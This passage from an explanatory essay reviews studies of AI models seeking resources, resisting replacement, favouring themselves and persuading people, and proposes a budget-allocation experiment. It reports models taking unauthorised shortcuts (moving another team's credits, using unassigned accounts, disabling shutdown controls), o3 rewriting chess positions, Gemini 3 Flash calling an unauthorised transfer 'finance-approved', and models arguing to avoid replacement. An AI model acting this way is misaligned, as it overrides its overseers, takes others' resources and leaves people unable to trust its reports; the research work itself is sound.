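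Conflicting instructions may not explain every case, since models sometimes overwrote the command even when researchers had explicitly told them not to. Another experiment, on chess, defined cheating loosely enough to include unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones. But one model, o3, tried to rewrite the positions on the board in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accepted that as cheating.

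### Taking resources to finish a job

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, designed a test that avoids several of these problems. They gave ten models ordinary computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team is running out of credits for its cloud service. The model can scale the service back and request an extension, or it can move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the model can run a training job under an account that has a larger allowance but was not assigned to it. Other shortcuts disable the controls that would shut down a machine.

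The test had seven jobs, each in eight versions. Every model did each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the files and accounts afterwards, so the main results didn't depend on anyone's interpretation of what the model had written.

The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 66.3% of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none. Three of the seven jobs accounted for 84.9% of the cases. The overall rate could therefore have been very different with other models or jobs. The table shows how often the models took the shortcut in six of the eight versions.

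| Version of the job | Shortcuts in 210 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, but with a critical task | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, but with vague rules | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

Giving the models permission to take the shortcut raised the rate at which they took it by 6.2 percentage points, and blocking the official route raised it by 15.7. The model had permission in 18 of the 86 cases behind the 5.1% figure, so that figure is not a rate of disobedience. Where the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route was open, the models took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or 2%.

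The models almost never took the shortcut when it was useless, even with permission. This is the expected result if they treated resources as a means to finish the job, as the argument for instrumental convergence assumes, rather than as an end in themselves.

When the official route was blocked in the credits job, the model GLM-5.1 scaled back what it safely could and was still 500 credits short. It then took the missing credits from another team and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. GLM-5.1 acted rather like an official with a narrow loyalty, but one run can't show why.

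Ignorance of the rules probably explains few of the cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records and confirmed that the model had taken a shortcut to further its task in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of these it had first tried the official route, and in 69 it had opened a document that set out the relevant limits. A few models then described their actions inaccurately. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved".

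A small follow-up suggests a simple remedy. With the official route blocked, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When the researchers gave them an approved way to report that they were stuck, they took it in 4 of 18. Reminding them of the policy worked equally well.

These were short jobs with no real colleagues to harm, and some models may have suspected a test without mentioning it. Similar behaviour has occurred outside such simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude worked around restrictions, with minimal real-world impact.

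### Does reinforcement learning increase the behaviour?

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so it might encourage the model to seek whatever helps it get those results. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for this effect in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. The model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of preferred and rejected answers (preference training), and finally from reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer.

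The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 prompts, on subjects such as evading shutdown, hacking computers and deceiving people. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response showed the behaviour in question.

| Stage of training | Responses showing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
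| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

Most of the early rise came before reinforcement learning began. The further rise to 46.1% is only six more prompts and could be due to chance, but the fall to 11.8% is much larger. A bigger version of the model also scored lower at the end of training (22.4%) than after the example answers (35.5%).

The direction of the change is more reliable than the percentages. GPT-4o and a second judge agreed on only 69% of responses on average, and on 55% at the peak. The prompts also tested only what the model wrote, not what it did. Extra money or authority doesn't help a model solve a maths problem, so Alparslan and colleagues' results don't show what would happen if developers rewarded models for long projects where more resources made success more likely.

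### Arguing to stay in operation

The closest existing test of self-advocacy is in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026), which asked 23 models whether an organisation should replace its AI system with one that scored slightly better. Each model considered the same case twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it was the old system and installing the new one when it was the new one.

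Across 1,000 cases, this happened 3.5% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.7% of the time with a version of Grok 4. The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. When cast as the system in use, a model often warned of switching costs and operational risks that nobody had mentioned, but it dismissed the same costs as negligible when cast as the replacement. The inconsistency was greatest when the new system was less than two percentage points better, which left the most room for argument.

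Migliarini and colleagues also had the models judge the cases as outsiders. When the gap was small, the models often preferred to keep the old system even as outsiders, so some reluctance to switch was reasonable. In general, though, their answers as outsiders were closer to their answers as the replacement than to their answers as the system in use. The most inconsistent models erred mainly by resisting replacement when they were the system in use, rather than by exaggerating when they were the replacement.

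Summerfield and colleagues' criticism also applies here. Migliarini and colleagues assigned each model a role, and the model may have argued for that role as a lawyer argues for a client. The researchers accept that their measure does not reveal motives.

How often the models accepted replacement depended on the successor. In a separate test with real product names and published scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials. It accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude had stronger results than Gemini 2.5 Pro. This difference is equally consistent with a system prioritizing a like-minded successor over its own survival and with a simple preference for a familiar brand.

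Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any challenger, including some with lower scores. Its consistency may therefore have come from deference rather than good judgement, and an institute that followed its advice could end up with a worse system.

### Does a model favour itself as an adviser?

No published experiment appears to have measured how hard a model argues for its own computing time, budget or authority. The closest evidence comes from tests of whether models give biased advice about products and companies connected with those models.

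Some models don't know which model they are unless someone tells them. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) made use of this in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, where they asked GPT-4o to rate security software on a seven-point scale. When they told it that it was ChatGPT, it gave an average of 5.74 to software that ran on GPT and 5.62 to software that ran on Gemini. When they told it that it was Gemini, it gave the GPT software 5.60 and the Gemini software 5.88. Only the assigned identity had changed, so it must have caused the reversal.

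Lehr and colleagues found similar effects when GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash assessed job candidates and medical chatbots. They estimated that the option linked to the model's assigned identity would come out ahead 65.6% of the time. In the experiments they repeated with an instruction to be neutral, the figure was still 64.9%. The differences in ratings were small, but they could decide between two closely matched proposals.

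Evidence on newer models is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether models' forecasts about artificial general intelligence depended on which company the question mentioned. Some models gave a higher estimate when the question named their own developer. GPT-5.5 did not, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9% lower when the company was Google. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), four models graded plans for defending computer networks after researchers swapped the names of the models credited with writing them. Over 108 comparisons, seeing its own name on a plan made no difference, on average, to the grade a model gave.

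A model that judges poorly can also appear to favour itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared models' apparent preference for their own answers with the errors they make anyway on questions they find hard to grade. On one set of questions, correcting for these errors cut the measured bias of Llama 3.1-8B from 49% to 3.2%. A test of self-advocacy would need a similar check, because a model that asks for too much computing time may simply be bad at estimating how much it needs.

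### Why persuasion matters

A biased request is harmful mainly when its readers don't recognize the bias. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they can. In 18,978 text conversations, AI systems and people tried to change participants' views on British policy issues or persuade them to give to charity. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did. They also raised donations by 21 pence out of a possible £1, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

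The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much information they could produce. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, the systems did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Participants were poor at spotting false claims, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. A budget committee might therefore benefit from requiring short requests and checking every figure in them.

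A brief conversation with a chatbot may change opinions more than long exposure to one. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points. The researchers concluded that ordinary experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into such a conversation.

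Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the large effects found in studies haven't appeared outside them. But a committee that asks an AI system how much computing time it needs has chosen to listen to its argument, so the meeting is closer to the single open conversation than to the eight weeks of hints.

The AI systems' effect on opinions also faded in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This is less reassuring for budgets than for elections held months later, because a committee that decides on the day of the conversation may be bound by its decision for a year. Committee members would probably know more about the subject than the study's participants did, which should help a little. The AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among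 less-informed ones.

### Honest requests and manipulation

An AI system that asks for more computing time isn't necessarily doing anything wrong, since the institute may need to know that a promising search will stop next week without another 20 units. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that standard, an honest request would make clear that the system itself would use the computing time, give accurate figures and leave the decision to the committee. A system that invented switching costs, or called an unapproved transfer "finance-approved", would be manipulating the committee.

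AI developers' rules for their models leave room for honest requests for resources. In its 2025 Model Spec, a published set of rules for its models, OpenAI told them not to pursue self-preservation or accumulate computing power as goals in themselves. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asked the model not to seek power in unauthorised ways. A model could follow both documents and still tell a committee why more computing time would help.

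Requiring accuracy should restrain bad requests more than good ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. Models that were free to lie could strengthen belief in the theories as well as weaken it. Telling them to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories.

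But a weak case for a budget is rarely as false as a conspiracy theory, and a system could mislead a committee with true statements. The food-safety chief would do this if she described the overdue inspections but left out her unfilled posts. An honest request should therefore include the strongest evidence against it, such as past searches that found nothing.

### Changing only who benefits

Researchers could run a better test by asking a model to divide a budget of money or computing time, and changing who receives it at random while keeping everything else the same. Donald Moynihan's experiment on public service motivation is a useful precedent for the budget task, because it asked people to set budgets instead of asking whether they liked to spend.

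Suppose the evidence again supports 20 units for the institute's drug search and 80 for the trial. The researchers tell some copies of the model that the model itself would run the search, others that a different AI system would, and others that a human team would. All three candidates have identical track records. The table gives invented results for four kinds of model, in units requested for the search.

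| What influences the model | It runs the search | Another AI system does | A human team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the evidence | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A preference for itself | 36 | 20 | 20 |
| A preference for AI systems | 36 | 36 | 20 |
| A preference for the search | 36 | 36 | 36 |

The last three models would look the same if researchers tested only the first condition. The last one is closest to a zealot because it favours more searching no matter who does it, but it might just be overestimating what the search will find. To check, researchers could first assign some copies of the model to the search and others to the trial. If each group then favoured its own project even when a human team would run it, the assignment must have created the attachment.

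The other AI system should sometimes be a successor with the same goal and sometimes a competitor, because Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the two so differently. The setting should also look like ordinary work. In Migliarini and colleagues' study, telling one reasoning model it was being evaluated appeared to cut its rate of inconsistent answers from 33% to 20%, although its results varied a lot between runs.

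Sample size would be less of a problem than with 140 students. If requests had a standard deviation of 20 units, about 250 runs in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 units. The runs would have to cover many projects, since thousands of repetitions of one story would show only how the model responds to that story.

Researchers could record more than the size of the request. They could put a few unfavourable facts in the model's files and count how many it passes on. They could then refuse the request and see whether the model accepts the decision, returns with new evidence or takes the units anyway. The blocked jobs in *Instrumental Choices* suggest that the model's response to a refusal would reveal more than its initial request.

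AI companies could collect similar evidence from their own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring how much computing power AI agents can allocate to experiments without human approval. If companies also recorded what the agents asked for, on whose behalf and with what results, they could see whether agents overestimate their own projects more than those of others.
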